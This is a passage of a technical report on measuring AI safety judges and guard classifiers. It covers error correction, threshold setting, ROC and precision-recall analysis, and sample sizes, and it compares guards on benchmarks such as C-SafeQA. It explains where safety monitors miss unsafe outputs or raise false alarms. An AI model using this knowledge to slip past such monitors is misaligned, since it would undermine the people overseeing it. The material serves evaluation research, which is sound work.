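Al-Tawaha and colleagues' main metric is stricter, counting an answer only if the assistant answered safely without memory and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory. Even so, the annotator confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases that the judge-based procedure found. The researchers argue that these errors can't create a false upward trend as memory grows, because none of the types of mistake they found depends on how much the assistant has stored. This is less certain given the table, where the FPR changed between no memory and some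 memory. An audit broken down by memory length would settle the matter. Their second experiment, on agents with access to files and passwords, provides better evidence for the trend. They planted unique strings in credential files and checked whether the strings leaked, which requires no judge. Leaks also increased with memory.

In the memory study, about half of all disagreements arose because the judge treated routine office work as a violation. In others, it cited a leak that wasn't in the answer or flagged a student receiving his own records. In the audio study, all 43 false alarms were responses that clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legal alternative, so this kind of error penalises models that explain their refusals.

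### When the reported rate is zero

Automated checks can also miss problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, but a human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with the step where customers confirm their orders.

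The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate when a gate flags nothing. The reported rate is then zero, which makes the correction's numerator −FPR, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate's lack of flags provides no information about the true defect rate.

Their case is unusual because the language model behind the gate had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the notes did not affect the result. The study is therefore better evidence about how one team used its judge's output than about what judges can detect.

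Finding no flags can be informative if recall has been measured and is high. Zhang and colleagues calculate that no flags in 100 conversations is compatible with a flag rate of up to 3.7%. Dividing that rate by recall gives an upper limit on the true rate, which is about 4% if recall is 95% and about 19% if recall is 20% (own calculation). As recall approaches zero, finding no flags no longer puts any limit on the true rate.

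They also show that if a gate with a recall of about 20% reported defects in 10% of conversations, the true defect rate would be 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a false positive rate of 5%. These figures are only illustrations, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the false positive rate and estimated recall from recurring patterns of defects rather than individual conversations.

### Where the correction breaks down

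The correction divides by J, which is recall plus specificity minus one, so it becomes unstable when J is close to zero. A judge with a low J flags safe outputs at almost the same rate as unsafe ones, so its reported rate barely depends on the true rate. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes about 1.1 points in the corrected rate if J is 0.94, but 10 points if J is 0.1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of the corrected rate, which contains the factor 1/J².

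Judges this weak do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When Mistral Large graded biology answers by the model Gemma 3 12B, J was only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. The correction works the same way whether the judge is identifying correct answers, as in this study, or unsafe ones.

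When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated FPR can make the corrected rate very inaccurate, even if J is high. At a true rate of 1%, the judge with 95% recall and a 1% FPR flags 1.94% of outputs. If a small validation set gave an FPR estimate of 1.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.47%, less than half the true rate. With an estimate of 2%, the corrected rate would be negative. Distinguishing an FPR of 1% from one of 1.5% takes thousands of labelled safe outputs.

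Error rates measured on one model's outputs may also be wrong for another's. Suppose two models are both unsafe 1% of the time, but the judge's FPR is 1% on the first and 3% on the second, perhaps because the second explains its refusals at length. The judge flags 1.9% of the first model's outputs and 3.9% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 1.0% and 3.1%, so the second model appears unsafe about three times as often, although the true rates are equal.

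Fiedler found differences of this kind in the biology test. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, about four times its J on Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with the same error rates there could produce a confident estimate that the wrong model was better. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each model and the difference between them. That requires labelled outputs from every model, including much of the labelling that researchers use shared error rates to avoid.

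The audio study shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between sets of responses, even within one project. On spoken versions of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench set, the judge flagged only 0.58% of one defended model's responses. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the 500-response audit gives a harm rate of about −15% (own calculation). A negative rate is impossible, so the judge's FPR on these responses must have been far below the audit's 13.7%. Lin and colleagues drew the audit sample from several models and types of attack, and its average error rates don't describe each of them.

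Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results vary just as much by setting. On answers written with memory, the judge's FPR was about 1% for real emails from the energy company Enron, 17% for an invented medical practice and 29% for an invented university office (own calculation).

A good pooled F1 can hide differences in false positive rate (FPR) between prompts. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 in the balanced audit, but its FPR ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models. Each prompt had only 48 responses, so part of that range may be chance, and a formal test didn't rule out equal rates. A second audit compared the scorer with the reference labels on 300 matched cases. The scorer's labels showed 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims with a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral one. The reference labels showed a difference of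 2.3 points, and the true difference could be zero.

Crayton corrected another comparison using separate error rates for each prompt. The correction reduced the scorer's difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference labels gave 7.0. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. Relabelling the same cases under both prompts gave a much more precise estimate, and Crayton recommends doing that whenever it is affordable.

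### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many judge labels with a few human ones. It doesn't need recall or FPR. People label a random sample of the outputs, and researchers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

In Liu and colleagues' validation set of 200 skills, the scanner flagged 60 and humans found 63 vulnerable, so the scanner's rate was 1.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference adds those 1.5 points to the scanner's rate for all skills, 26.1%, which gives an estimate of 27.6% (own calculation). This is close to the Rogan-Gladen figure of 26.5%, but the two methods make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample with the same base rate as the full set. The validation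 set didn't quite meet this requirement, because Liu and colleagues drew equally from two marketplaces of unequal size. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the base rates to differ as long as recall and FPR are the same in the sample and the full set.

With a proper random sample, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues proved that its variance is lower in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Its precision also declines more gently as J falls, according to Fiedler. However, it generally needs human labels for each model under test.

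When harmful outputs are rare, there is a limit to how much any of these methods can gain from a judge. The comparison here is with using only the human labels. It applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to a judge with 95% recall and a 1% FPR, assuming a random labelled sample and a very large number of unlabelled outputs (own calculation).

| Change in variance compared with human labels alone | Base rate 30% | Base rate 1% |
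|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | −89% | +17% |
| Prediction-powered inference | −90% | +4% |
| PPI++ | −90% | −46% |

At a base rate of 1%, two of the three methods are worse than ignoring the judge's labels. The judge mislabels 1.04% of outputs, so its errors are about as common as harmful outputs, and counting them in a small sample is just as noisy as counting harmful outputs directly.

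Human review is more efficient at low base rates if people check the outputs that the judge has flagged. Their verdicts give the precision, and the true rate is the reported rate × precision / recall. In the example with 100,000 outputs and a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read 1,094 flagged outputs and find 95 unsafe ones. Dividing by a recall of 95% gives 100, the correct number. The calculation doesn't use the FPR, and an error in recall has a modest effect. If someone believed that recall was 85%, the estimate would be 112. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when Pinterest's measured rate suddenly rises. They rerun the labelling and send the flagged posts that most influence the estimate to policy experts before accepting the increase as real.

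## How can classifiers be compared when their thresholds differ?

A classifier's recall and false positive rate (FPR) depend on its threshold as well as on how well it tells safe outputs from unsafe ones. The lenient, middle and strict classifiers in the earlier example could be one classifier run at three thresholds. The fairest way to compare classifiers is to set their thresholds so that they all have the same FPR, then compare their recall. This requires a score for every output. A judge that returns only a label has one fixed pair of recall and FPR, called its operating point, so a tester can rank two such judges only in some cases.

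### Getting a score from a written verdict

A guard model computes a probability for every possible first token before it outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Chu and colleagues used these probabilities to score text with Llama Guard 3 and with TWGuard, their fine-tuned version of it. The score is the first token's probability if that token is "unsafe", and one minus its probability if it is "safe". For example, if the guard outputs "safe" with a probability of 0.9, the text gets a score of 0.1.

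*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) instead divides the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". The two methods differ only if the model gives some probability to other tokens. If "safe" has a probability of 0.90, "unsafe" 0.06 and all other tokens 0.04, the first method gives 0.10 and the second about 0.06.

When a commercial model hides its token probabilities, a tester can ask it to state its confidence as a number, but this works badly at low FPRs. Chegini and colleagues tried both methods on QwQ-32B with its reasoning switched off. At an FPR of 1%, they caught an average of 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated confidence. This is probably because stated confidence takes few distinct values, so many texts tie. If 3% of safe texts share the highest value, the tester has to flag all of them or none, and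 no threshold gives an FPR of 1%.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that gets its score from the text instead of the verdict. The guard hides parts of the text and estimates how probable the hidden words are, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. If these probabilities were exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test with the same FPR could have higher recall. The guard only estimates them, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that it beats an ordinary guard.

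### ROC and precision-recall curves

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a classifier's recall against its FPR at every threshold, from one that flags nothing to one that flags everything. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 1 if every unsafe output scores higher than every safe one and 0.5 if scores are random, whatever the base rate.

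The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an area close to the base rate, or about 0.20 on a test set with 20% unsafe prompts. On such a test set, Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning raised a guard's area from 0.654 to 0.970. The same guard would have a smaller area on traffic with 1% unsafe prompts because precision falls with the base rate, so these areas are not comparable across test sets with different base rates.

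If one classifier's ROC curve is level with or above another's everywhere, the ROC area and the precision-recall area rank the two classifiers the same way. When the curves cross, the areas can disagree, and according to *Resolving power* (2023) the precision-recall area favours the classifier that does better at low FPRs. Many people recommend the precision-recall area for this reason when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that advice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They argue that the precision-recall area isn't generally better for imbalanced data and can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. The measured precision-recall curve is also imprecise when the sample is small and has few positives.

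### What the ROC area can hide

The ROC area averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a classifier that catches nothing at those FPRs can still have an area of almost 0.99. The invented example below compares two classifiers whose ROC curves are straight lines between the points given and the corners of the plot.

| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
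|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1% FPR | 60% | 10% |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 68% | 95% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Q has the larger area because it is much better at FPRs that no chatbot operator would accept. When the FPR is limited to 1%, P catches six times as many unsafe outputs as Q. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of area to evaluate jailbreak detectors for the same reason. They recommend recall at a stated low FPR as the main measure, with the area as a supplement.

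Chegini and colleagues found such a crossing in real classifiers when they tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps. For Lynx 8B, which detects answers that a source text doesn't support, reasoning increased the ROC area but lowered recall at FPRs below 1%. Reasoning also made their safety classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, more accurate, but lowered its average recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%.

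The cause seems to be overconfidence. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterward. Safe texts with scores that high force the threshold up, and most unsafe texts then fall below it. At its default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier had a recall of 76.9%, but its FPR was 15.3%.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

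Measuring recall at a fixed FPR takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on safe outputs reserved for this purpose, and sort their scores from highest to lowest.
2. Set the threshold so that only the permitted share of scores lies above it. With 1,000 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, because ten scores are higher.
3. Keep that threshold and run the classifier on the unsafe outputs. The share that scores above it is the recall at 1% FPR.
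4. Measure the FPR again on other safe outputs, to check that the threshold really keeps it near 1%.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report this measure for a guard they trained on financial, medical and legal text. The table gives their results for classifying responses in those three fields. Recall and FPR are averages over the fields, and the default recall is one minus the published miss rate.

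| Guard | F1 | FPR at default threshold | Recall at default threshold | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 92.7% | 6.8% | 89.5% | 64.2% | 86.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.2% | 9.3% | 76.1% | 48.1% | 65.1% |
| WildGuard | 77.4% | 1.1% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3% | 33.0% | 73.9% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 9.3% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 36.3% | 58.5% |

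ExpGuard's F1 is 15 points higher than WildGuard's, but at 1% FPR the two catch the same share of unsafe responses. Most of the F1 gap therefore comes from WildGuard's stricter default threshold. On prompts, ExpGuard also leads at low FPRs, with a recall of 86.2% at 1% FPR compared with WildGuard's 67.0%.

At 5% FPR, ShieldGemma catches more than twice as many unsafe responses as Llama Guard 2, even though its F1 is very low and worse than Llama Guard 2's. It ranks unsafe responses above safe ones fairly well, but almost no unsafe responses reach its default threshold. Similarly, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that on text from Southeast Asia, the F1 of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, a peak at 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only about 0.2, so these guards' scores are probably too low.

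The figures at 1% FPR are imprecise because they depend on very few false alarms. The published percentages imply that the test set has 204 safe financial responses, 187 medical and 124 legal, so a 1% FPR allows two false alarms in finance and one in each of the other fields (own calculation). One wrongly labelled safe response could noticeably change a guard's recall. The figures at 5% FPR are more reliable because they allow six to ten false alarms per field.

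Choi and colleagues also point out that the measure is undefined for the HarmBench prompts, because they are all harmful and FPR can only be calculated from safe examples. A tester could set the threshold on safe prompts from another dataset, but the result would then depend on how closely those prompts resemble the ones the guard will receive in use.

### Comparing judges that return only a label

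A judge that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust. A third label helps a little by allowing two operating points, as with Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. In Chu and colleagues' test, the strict mode had roughly three times the FPR of the loose mode.

A judge with both higher recall and lower FPR than another is the better choice at any base rate, however the two types of error are weighted. Its precision and F1 are also higher on any test set where both judges keep these rates. This comparison applies only to the judges as currently set up, and the other judge might do better with a different prompt or with access to its token probabilities.

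Often one judge has higher recall and the other has lower FPR. A tester can then ask whether random flagging would close the gap. Suppose judge A has the lower FPR and the lower recall. If a program also flags a random share q of the outputs that A passes, A's rates become

- recall = recall of A + q × (1 − recall of A)
- FPR = FPR of A + q × (1 − FPR of A)

The tester chooses q so that the FPR equals judge B's. If A's recall is now higher than B's, B performs worse than A with random flags added, and B's extra recall over the original A doesn't show greater ability. The check also works in the other direction. Dropping a random share of B's flags lowers its recall and FPR by the same proportion, so the tester can match A's FPR and compare the two recalls there.

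If neither judge does better on either check, the two points could lie on a single ROC curve, and we can't tell from the data whether the judges differ in ability or only in strictness. The choice then depends on the base rate and the harm from each type of error, and can be made using the break-even ratio given earlier.

### General models and guards in Safety-Flag

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six general-purpose models with four guards on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models answered "(A)" to flag an item or "(B)" not to flag it. The table leaves out Ethics, a benchmark of moral judgements, because Hu didn't test the guards on it. The averages for the general-purpose models were calculated for this report from the results for each benchmark.

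| | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 9% |
| **Guards** | | |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis | 19% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% |

Thresholds alone can't explain some of these differences. WildGuard has fewer misses and fewer false positives than Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama Guard 3 has fewer of both than OLMo. Llama-3.1-8B misses slightly fewer harmful items than WildGuard, but its FPR is 82%. If WildGuard flagged extra items at random until it reached the same FPR, it would catch about 98% of harmful items, compared with 91% for Llama-3.1-8B (own calculation). However, WildGuard has an advantage because its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

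WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, in contrast, may differ only in how strict they are. WildGuard catches 24 percentage points more of the harmful items but also flags 8 points more of the harmless ones, and neither guard would beat the other if some of its decisions were made at random. If 1% of items were harmful, WildGuard would be the better choice when a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm (own calculation). ShieldGemma's many misses could also be partly due to its threshold, as they were in Choi and colleagues' test. Hu attributes the misses to ShieldGemma's policy, which covers only four types of harm, and both explanations may be right.

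Hu swapped the letters so that "(B)" meant flag, and the error rates changed a lot even though the items and the task stayed the same. On WildGuard's test prompts, Gemma's FPR fell from 25% to 6% while its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. OLMo's FPR rose from 5% to 31% while its miss rate fell from 33% to 9%. These changes look just like a change of threshold, so a good part of the difference between "strict" and "lenient" general models may come from a preference for one letter.

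With the original letters, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After the swap it flagged 33%, while the share of harmful prompts it missed rose only from 0% to 3%. On WildGuard's prompts, both error rates fell after the swap, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The original format had therefore made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as stricter.

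Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses, but this holds only if the threshold stays at 0.5. Hu released confidence scores for individual items, so other researchers could adjust the thresholds to give most of these models the same FPR and then compare their recall.

### Why the threshold needs its own data

If a tester sets the threshold on the same safe examples used to measure the FPR, the measured FPR automatically meets the limit, but the FPR on new examples will usually be higher. For example, ExpGuard's test set has 124 safe legal responses, and the lowest threshold that allows one false alarm among them gives a measured FPR of 0.8%. A new response of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 125th by score, and it triggers a false alarm if it ranks first or second. The expected FPR is therefore 2/125, or 1.6%, twice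 the measured rate (own calculation). Picking the threshold with the best F1 on the test set inflates the result in a similar way. Google's team avoided this problem by choosing the thresholds for its Gemini probes on separate validation data.

Setting thresholds on separate data from the same source solves only part of the problem, because real traffic may differ from that data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2% on these prompts, depending on which of four chat models it was protecting.

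*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested classifiers that judge images together with text. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on training data gave about 6% on the same benchmark's test data, but 16.2% to 17.4% on a different benchmark. Even when the scores were calibrated first, the FPR on the second benchmark was at least 17.4%. An operator who needs a particular FPR should therefore set the threshold on a sample of their own traffic, and reset it when the traffic changes.

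### How many examples a test needs

A test with no false alarms doesn't show that the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent safe examples is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 100 safe examples, the upper limit on its true FPR is about 3%. WildGuard raised none on the 187 safe medical responses in Choi and colleagues' test, so its true FPR could be as high as 1.6%. Anthropic's newer system flags 0.05% of traffic, and it takes about 6,000 safe examples with no false alarms to show that an FPR is below that level. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of examples, so the test needs about 9,500. Near-copies of the same prompt add much less information than independent examples, so the number of distinct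 prompts matters more than the total.

TWGuard's published FPR of 0.2% means one false alarm among 532 safe prompts. The 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.0% (own calculation). Qwen3Guard's strict mode raised 21 false alarms on the same prompts, so TWGuard is clearly better on this measure, but one false alarm is too few to support a figure as exact as "94.9% fewer".

Recall has the same problem when unsafe examples are few. In Chegini and colleagues' results for responses to XSTest prompts, the reasoning classifier had a recall of 97.4% at its default threshold, which fits 76 of 78 unsafe responses. The simplest interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 93.9% to 100.9%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval stays within 0 and 100%:

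(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

If a classifier catches 76 of 78 unsafe responses, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 91.1% to 99.3% (own calculation). It could therefore miss anywhere from fewer than one in a hundred unsafe responses to almost one in eleven. With the same recall on 1,000 unsafe responses, the interval would be 96.3% to 98.2%.

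For recall at a fixed FPR, this interval is too narrow, because it treats the threshold as known when the tester has estimated it from a limited number of safe examples. The effect can be large when scores are bunched together. At a 5% FPR, the same classifier's recall on the XSTest responses fell from 97.4% to 2.6% (2 of 78), because some safe responses scored as high as nearly all the unsafe ones. A slightly different sample of safe responses could move the threshold past most of the unsafe ones. Resampling the safe and unsafe examples together, and resetting the threshold each time, gives an interval that includes this uncertainty.

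## What do tests of safety judges show when several metrics are reported together?

Judges with nearly equal F1 scores can make very different errors, which become visible when tests also report recall and the false positive rate (FPR). In a large Chinese-language test, two judges have an F1 of about 34%, but one raises almost twice as many false alarms as the other. Both F1 scores are barely higher than that of a program that flags everything. In another comparison of nine judges, the one with the lowest F1 misses fewer harmful responses than seven of the other eight. A judge's recall and FPR also hold only for the written policy it applies.

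### The C-SafeQA benchmark

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, describe C-SafeQA, a benchmark of model responses to harmful requests in Chinese. They wrote 538 requests based on an internal safety policy and turned them into 8,877 disguised versions. Four models answered every version once, producing 35,508 responses. Seven guard models then judged each response together with its request. According to SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA* documentation, the reference labels depend only on the response, so a refusal is labelled safe however dangerous the request was.

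Three large models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) gave each response an initial label of safe, unsafe or disputed. The amount of further checking depended on whether the models agreed.

| Verdicts of the three models | Provisional label | Share that experts checked |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The shared verdict | 20% |
| Two against one | Verdict of a fourth model, Opus 4.8 | 40% |
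| All different | Verdict of Opus 4.8 | 80% |

Three safety experts labelled the selected cases independently, discussed those they disagreed on, and overruled the models where necessary. Yang and colleagues excluded the 465 responses still in dispute from the metrics. Of the remaining 35,043 responses, 7,040 (20.1%) were unsafe.

This procedure focuses the experts' time on cases where the models disagree, but it can miss errors that all three models share, because nobody checked 80% of the unanimous cases. A judge that correctly classified a case the three models had mislabeled would then be marked wrong. None of the seven judges helped to make the labels, though, so the test doesn't compare any of them with its own verdicts.

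### Seven judges on the same responses

The metrics below leave out replies with no readable verdict. Qwen3Guard appears twice because its third label, "disputed", can count as safe or unsafe. The last row and the last column are our own calculations.

| Judge | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% | 54.8% | 24% |
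| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 52.7% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% | 52.6% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% | 49.1% | 15% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.65% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.13% | 65.0% | 34.1% | 7% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 64% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 20.1% | 33.5% | 100% |

Accuracy is not very informative here, because it is between 80.1% and 83.6% for every judge except PolyGuard, and a program that never flagged anything would be 79.9% accurate (own calculation).

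The measured rate of unsafe answers from the four models ranges from 7% to 64%, depending on which of these judges is used. The rate based on the reference labels is 20%. YuFeng-XGuard comes closest, at 23%, but only because its roughly 2,600 misses offset most of its 3,500 false alarms (own calculation).

Choosing a judge for responses like these is fairly easy, even though, as Yang and colleagues stress, none is best on every metric. When errors are weighted by how bad they are, YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest total as long as a missed harm is at least about 1.25 times as bad as a false alarm (own calculation). It still misses more than a third of the unsafe responses.

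### Two judges with an F1 of 34%

The F1 scores of NeMo Guard and WildGuard differ by half a point. NeMo Guard's recall on unsafe responses is 2.5 percentage points higher, but it also flags 5.65% of safe responses, compared with 3.13% for WildGuard.

Flagging extra responses at random would raise WildGuard's recall almost as much as switching to NeMo Guard would. If a random 2.6% of the responses that WildGuard passes were also flagged, its FPR would rise to NeMo Guard's level and its recall to 25.1%, compared with NeMo Guard's 25.7% (own calculation). NeMo Guard is the better choice on this set only if a miss is at least 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. F1 puts it slightly ahead because, at scores this low, F1 gives a miss nearly five times the weight of a false alarm.

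Both judges have F1 scores within about a point of the 33.5% that flagging every response would earn, yet their flags are far more informative. Of the responses WildGuard flags, 65% are unsafe, compared with 20% of all responses. A judge that rarely flags responses but is usually right when it does can therefore get almost the same F1 score as a program that flags everything without reading the text.

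WildGuard's results also show why a low FPR should be reported with recall. It has the lowest FPR and the highest precision of the seven guards, but it misses 77% of the unsafe responses. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of 11 guard models, highlights low FPRs only among models with a recall of at least 50%. In C-SafeQA, only YuFeng-XGuard and the stricter version of Qwen3Guard would meet that cutoff. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it prevents a guard that flags almost nothing from ranking best on FPR.

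### A judge that flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones

PolyGuard flags 68.9% of the safe responses but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones (its recall), so on this set a response it flags is less likely to be unsafe than one it doesn't flag. Reporting only recall would hide this and make PolyGuard look as good as Llama Guard 4, whose recall is slightly lower. Reversing all of PolyGuard's labels would raise its F1 from 21% to 40%, above both NeMo Guard and WildGuard (own calculation).

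Yang and colleagues divide the disguised requests into 21 groups. The problem is most extreme in three of them, where PolyGuard flags between 98.7% and 99.95% of the safe responses. High recall in those groups therefore doesn't show that PolyGuard can tell unsafe responses from safe ones.

Language alone doesn't explain these results, because in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* PolyGuard has an F1 of 79.1% on Chinese translations of BeaverTails responses but only 54.2% on Chinese translations of XSTest responses. PolyGuard may be reacting to the request instead of the response. Every request in C-SafeQA seeks harmful content, so a judge that did this would flag many refusals. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

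### What the pooled rates hide

Overall recall and FPR can hide large differences between the kinds of cases in a test. In two of the 21 groups, no judge caught more than 26.4% of the unsafe responses. These two groups contain almost a quarter of all the unsafe responses, so they lower every judge's overall recall. YuFeng-XGuard's recall is at least 77% on the other 19 groups, compared with 63.5% overall (own calculation). In another group, the median judge flagged 42% of the safe responses.

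Yang and colleagues also compare the judges' "conflict rates" (one minus accuracy) on the original and the disguised requests. They split the responses into seven categories of harm, which gives 49 combinations of judge and category. The conflict rate is higher for disguised requests in 45 of them.

This is weak evidence that disguises make judges less reliable, because the base rate of unsafe responses also changed. Only 1.8% of the responses to the original requests were unsafe. If WildGuard had the same recall and FPR on both sets, its conflict rate would still rise from 4.5% to 17.9%, because it misses most unsafe responses and the disguised set has more of them (own calculation). Recall and FPR for each set would show how much the judges got worse.

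### Qwen3Guard's "disputed" label

Qwen3Guard's middle label is "controversial", which C-SafeQA renames "disputed". It covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. To create training examples, the Qwen Team split its data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose model on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the team marked any text on which the pair disagreed as controversial. The label therefore works like the range of scores between a strict threshold and a loose one.

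In C-SafeQA, Qwen3Guard gives this label to about 3,300 responses, of which 31% are unsafe by the reference labels (own calculation). Counting them as unsafe instead of safe raises recall from 45.4% to 60.2% and FPR from 6.8% to 14.9%. F1 rises only from 52.6% to 54.8%, although the guard misses about 1,000 fewer unsafe responses and raises about 2,300 more false alarms. The measured harm rate goes from 15%, which is too low, to 24%, which is too high.

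A "disputed" reference label means that the reviewing process could not settle whether a response was safe, which is different from Qwen3Guard labeling the response disputed. Yang and colleagues exclude responses whose reference label is disputed. They keep responses that only Qwen3Guard labels disputed and report results for both ways of counting them.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also gives F1 for both modes, but its headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. On English prompts, the largest model averages 90.0% this way, ahead of PolyGuard's 87.0%. With one mode throughout, it would average 86.2% (strict) or 86.3% (loose), slightly below PolyGuard (own calculation). The Qwen Team says it switches modes because benchmarks follow different policies, and an operator who knows their own policy can choose the mode that fits it. But PolyGuard had only one setting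 in the comparison, so the 90.0% partly reflects the benefit of choosing the mode after seeing the results.

### Safe answers to risky questions

In C-SafeQA, the false positive rate measures how often a judge flags safe responses, such as refusals and warnings, to harmful requests. The benchmark has no ordinary questions, so it can't show how often a judge would flag normal use, as Yang and colleagues point out. YuFeng-XGuard's 12.4% rate therefore doesn't mean that it would block one in eight chatbot answers. Its rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's was in Google's tests.

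These false alarms also matter more in a benchmark than in a filter. If a filter blocks a refusal to a harmful request, the user loses little. In a benchmark, every flagged refusal counts as an unsafe answer, which makes the tested model look less safe than it is.

### Encoders and decoders

A decoder, like the guards and judges discussed so far, generates text token by token. An encoder reads the whole text at once and returns a score without generating any text, which makes it much faster. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two Ettin encoders on the majority votes of seven decoder judges, then compared all nine on 42,899 responses from four recent models. Four of the decoder judges use methods from existing benchmarks (AILuminate, SorryBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT), and another is a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5.

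The table pairs each judge's F1 with its false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate. Jeon and colleagues don't list FPRs, so those in the last column were calculated for this report from precision and recall.

| Judge | F1 | Rank by F1 | FNR | Rank by FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 0.767 | 1 | 20.8% | 5 | 1.4% |
| SorryBench | 0.706 | 2 | 11.2% | 3 | 3.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.615 | 3 | 49.3% | 7 | 0.7% |
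| Ettin-150M (encoder) | 0.547 | 4 | 42.2% | 6 | 2.7% |
| Ettin-400M (encoder) | 0.449 | 5 | 14.6% | 4 | 9.9% |
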